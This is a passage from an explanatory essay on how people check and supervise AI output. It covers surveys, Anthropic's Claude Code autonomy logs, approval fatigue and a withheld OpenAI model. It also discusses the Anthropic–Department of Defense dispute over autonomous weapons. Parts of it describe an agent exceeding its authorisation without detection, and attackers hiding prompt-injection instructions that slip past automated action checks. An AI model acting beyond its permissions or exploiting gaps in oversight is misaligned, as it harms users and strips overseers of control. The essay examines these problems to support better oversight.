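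The problem is worse for the strongest models. In May 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, at "at least 16 hours", and said that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model often fails, and it has few that are long enough. Suppose it had ten tasks of about 20 hours and a model succeeded at six. The model's true success rate could be anywhere from about 31 to 83 percent, so its horizon could be well below 20 hours or far above it. Writing new tasks of that length and paying experts to complete them is slow and expensive, and models keep improving in the meantime.

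### What people report about checking

Poor guesses about where a model fails would matter less if people checked its answers, but many say they don't always do so. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites a worldwide survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66 percent of employees reported relying on AI output without checking its accuracy, and over half reported mistakes at work because of AI. In an EY survey the paper also cites, fewer than a third of users said they regularly checked.

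These figures are self-reported. The 66 percent figure doesn't show how often people skipped the check or what was at stake, and skipping it is reasonable for something like the wording of a party invitation. KPMG and EY also sell advice on managing AI, so they benefit when employers worry about careless use.

Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland, around the end of 2024. About two thirds of the users had noticed a language model inventing facts. When asked how such errors had affected their trust, 49 percent of users reported no change, 20 percent a small loss and 31 percent a large loss. Some of those reporting a large loss had never heard of the problem and apparently lost trust when the questionnaire showed them an example.

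About one in nine respondents said they adjusted their trust to the importance of the task. One reported trusting the answers completely when a mistake would be acceptable, and 70 to 80 percent when the answer had to be right. A chatbot's accuracy doesn't depend on how much is at stake, so someone with calibrated trust would expect the same accuracy in both cases and check more carefully in the second. This respondent may well have done that and described it as a change in trust, which makes such surveys hard to compare with a system's actual performance.

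Software engineers have more practice at checking than most people, because they routinely test and review code. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 119 software practitioners in 17 countries. Most said they would not be comfortable putting a language model's code into live systems without human review, and a few more would skip review only for non-critical tasks. Yet about half said they often or very often turned to a model before documentation or colleagues. Senior engineers reported this less than others.

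The researchers point out that these kinds of reliance are separate. An engineer may check every line a model writes and still never ask the colleague who knows the whole approach is wrong. Tests of the code would not reveal that overreliance.

The survey's numbers are open to doubt. A clear majority said they had often ignored coworkers or meetings and trusted a model to complete their work, but that question combined several behaviours. More than half also reported often feeling restless without a model. But when asked to describe a day without one, 35 of the 119 expected little or no difference, and few mentioned any distress. The researchers recruited participants mainly through a website where people answer surveys for pay, and they don't claim that their sample represents software engineers in general.

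### What people do when a researcher can see

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, recorded whether people checked a chatbot's answers instead of asking them whether they had. Their 199 participants each answered six factual questions, such as which South American country has the most kinds of plants after Brazil. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which was right for three questions, chosen at random, and wrong for the other three. Participants could consult any website, and a browser extension recorded the addresses they visited.

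Participants accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones, even though they could search the whole web. Whether they checked an answer depended mostly on their existing attitude to chatbots, and less on the answer itself. Some checked everything, which uses up much of the time a chatbot could save, while others checked nothing and so would accept any mistake that sounded plausible.

Participants had little chance to do better by choosing which answers to check. The researchers assigned the wrong answers at random, so hard questions were no more likely to have them than easy ones, unlike with a real chatbot. Participants also earned ten pence for each question they answered, which gave them little reason to spend time on a search. Someone deciding whether to take a medicine might check more.

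A version of the chatbot with a warm conversational style led participants to agree with wrong answers more often than a neutral version did. Participants who consulted a second AI source were more accurate, but those who searched the web were not. Participants chose their own sources, so those who consulted a second AI may just have been better at the task.

### Logs of a coding agent

Checking an agent is harder than checking an answer, because the agent may take dozens of actions before it produces anything to read. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the largest public record of how people supervise agents. It covers Claude Code, the company's programming agent, from late 2025 to early 2026. By default, Claude Code asks permission for each action, but users can turn on automatic approval for all actions. They can also interrupt it during a turn, which lasts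 from when it starts working until it stops.

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

(For automatic approval, new users are those with fewer than 50 sessions, and experienced ones have about 750.)

Experienced users approve fewer actions one by one but interrupt the work more often. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening when something goes wrong. This is plausible, partly because someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one and has less need to interrupt.

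The logs don't show whether people intervened at the right moments. By Claude's own classification, users most often interrupted to supply missing information or a correction (32 percent of interruptions), but 17 percent of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, the user already had enough help. To measure appropriate reliance, Anthropic would also need to know how many bad actions users allowed and how many good ones they stopped.

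Experienced users also differ from typical newcomers in more than experience. The figures on automatic approval cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when Anthropic published the figures in February 2026 had averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the agent had probably stopped using it long before reaching 750 sessions.

Some of Anthropic's data suggest that giving Claude more freedom was justified. Between August and December 2025, Claude's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But these employees know the system unusually well, and some of the improvement may have come from the way they used it.

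The agent also stops on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. This form of abstention suggests that the agent can recognise its own uncertainty to some extent. Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or fail to ask when it should.

Customers can also build their own agents on Anthropic's models. In a sample of about a million actions by such agents, 73 percent appeared to have a person involved in some way and only 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible. People were involved less often in complex tasks (67 percent of actions) than in the simplest ones (87 percent), although a mistake in a complex task may be harder to notice.

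Anthropic owns all these logs and sells the product they describe. Its staff couldn't read the conversations, for privacy reasons, so they had Claude classify them, and outside researchers can't check the results against the originals. The company concludes that models can handle more autonomy than users give them. One of its reasons is that METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 is almost five hours, while only one turn in a thousand in Claude Code lasts longer than about 42 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that the figures aren't directly comparable, because METR's is the time a person would need for a task and its own is the time the agent runs. METR's figure is also based on a 50 percent success rate, which is a weak reason to leave an agent alone for longer.

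### Approving without looking

Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports that users approve 93 percent of the actions that agents ask permission to take. This rate alone doesn't show whether users are careless, because most requests may deserve approval. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and a user should refuse 50 of them. A careful user who refuses those 50 and 20 harmless ones has an approval rate of 93 percent, as does a careless user who refuses 70 harmless requests and approves all 50 bad ones.

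Still, few people can read hundreds of similar requests attentively. Anthropic has introduced an "auto mode" for Claude Code, in which software checks each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous, so the user doesn't have to approve every step. The programmer Simon Willison considers this better than constant requests for approval. But he pointed out in August 2026 that auto mode would not have prevented the action in 11 percent of the cases under discussion. He worries less about accidents, such as an agent deleting the wrong files, than about prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. An attacker can look for whatever the software misses, so a rate measured on past accidents is a poor guide to this danger.

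Long experience without an accident can also mislead. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "calibration debt" for reliance that grows faster than the evidence justifies. It grows because the system usually works and its serious failures are too rare to correct people's impression of it. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in one of every 500 sessions. After 250 sessions, about 61 percent of users would never have seen one, and could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the agent is safe. Even after 750 sessions, 22 percent would still not have seen one.

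Kasneci and Kasneci present no measurements of their own, and Anthropic's logs are not enough to establish whether users are building up such a debt. Users approve actions automatically more often as they gain experience, but the agents have also improved. Kasneci and Kasneci propose sorting actions by risk. An agent could take low-risk actions freely, but would need a person's confirmation for medium-risk actions and an independent check for high-risk ones. People would then see fewer requests and might read them more carefully. The scheme depends on someone classifying the actions correctly in advance, which is difficult because deleting a file may be harmless in one project and disastrous in another.

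### Withholding a model

A developer can also decide not to release a model. In September 2026 Reuters reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do.

An agent can complete its task correctly and still do something it wasn't allowed to do. For example, an agent told to fix an error in one program might fix it and also change the settings of another program that it had no permission to touch. The agent would still pass an accuracy test. The user might also consider the work a success, because the error is fixed and she has no reason to check the other program.

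One user would see too few cases to learn how often such a model exceeds its authority, as with the X-ray software's rare failures. But if the model did so in one task out of 1,000 and customers gave it a million tasks a day, it would exceed its authority 1,000 times a day. The developer can measure the rate in tests and bears some responsibility for the total, so it has better information and a stronger reason to act than any one user.

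Withholding a model also deprives people of it for tasks where it would have behaved well. Customers can keep using the previous model, so they lose only what the new one would have done better. OpenAI could in principle have released GPT-6.1 Astra with tight technical limits on its permissions. This would have restricted customers less, but safety would have depended on limits that a capable agent might find a way around.

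### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

In early 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, disagreed over who may restrict a model's use. Anthropic's terms barred the department from using Claude in fully autonomous weapons. They also barred mass surveillance of Americans, mainly to protect civil liberties. The department wanted both limits removed.

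Anthropic based its argument about weapons on reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that even fully autonomous weapons might one day be essential to national defence, but that today's best AI systems weren't reliable enough to control them and that using the systems this way would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He said such weapons would also need safeguards that don't yet exist, and that Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make the systems more reliable.

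The department said it must be able to use the models it buys for every lawful purpose. It said it did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement or for mass surveillance, which it noted was illegal. It objected to a private company deciding what the armed forces could do in an operation, and believed those limits should be set by the law and the people accountable to the law. When Anthropic refused, the department designated the company a supply-chain risk, and in March Anthropic sued.

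Both sides said they didn't want Claude to run such weapons now, but they disagreed about whether the supplier or the user should have the power to prevent it. Anthropic knows more about how its model fails in tests, while the department knows more about the conditions of a mission and what its soldiers could do without the model. Anthropic might restrict the model's use too much, since it gains nothing from a mission's success and suffers if its model kills the wrong people. The department might restrict it too little if it fears falling behind an enemy. Neither side supported its position with a public comparison of how often such a weapon and a human crew would attack the wrong target. Directive 3000.09 doesn't settle the disagreement, because it doesn't ban such weapons.

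In a policy paper published in April, ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group) gives technical reasons for caution. Older systems such as Patriot and Aegis follow rules written by programmers, so engineers can trace the cause of a mistake. A modern AI system learns its rules from data and can become unreliable without warning when conditions differ from those in its training. A system trained on aerial images of Houston may do badly on images of Germany or Russia while appearing just as confident.

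ARI also acknowledges strong reasons for autonomy. An enemy will try to jam the link between a drone and its operator, and a drone that needs a person's approval is useless once the link is lost. But without the link, nobody can stop a drone that chooses the wrong target. A block that applied whenever the link failed would make the weapon unavailable when the armed forces most want it.

The group wants Congress to require that a person have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks. Commanders could waive the rule, and defences against fast attacks would be exempt. Five seconds may be enough to stop an attack that is obviously wrong, but the crew that shot down the British Tornado had about a minute and still accepted the system's mistake. ARI also wants to bar the department from signing a contract for an AI system until the developer has tested it and documented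 its training data, its known failures and the uses it suits. This would help the department decide where to allow a weapon, if the test conditions resembled those in which soldiers would use it.
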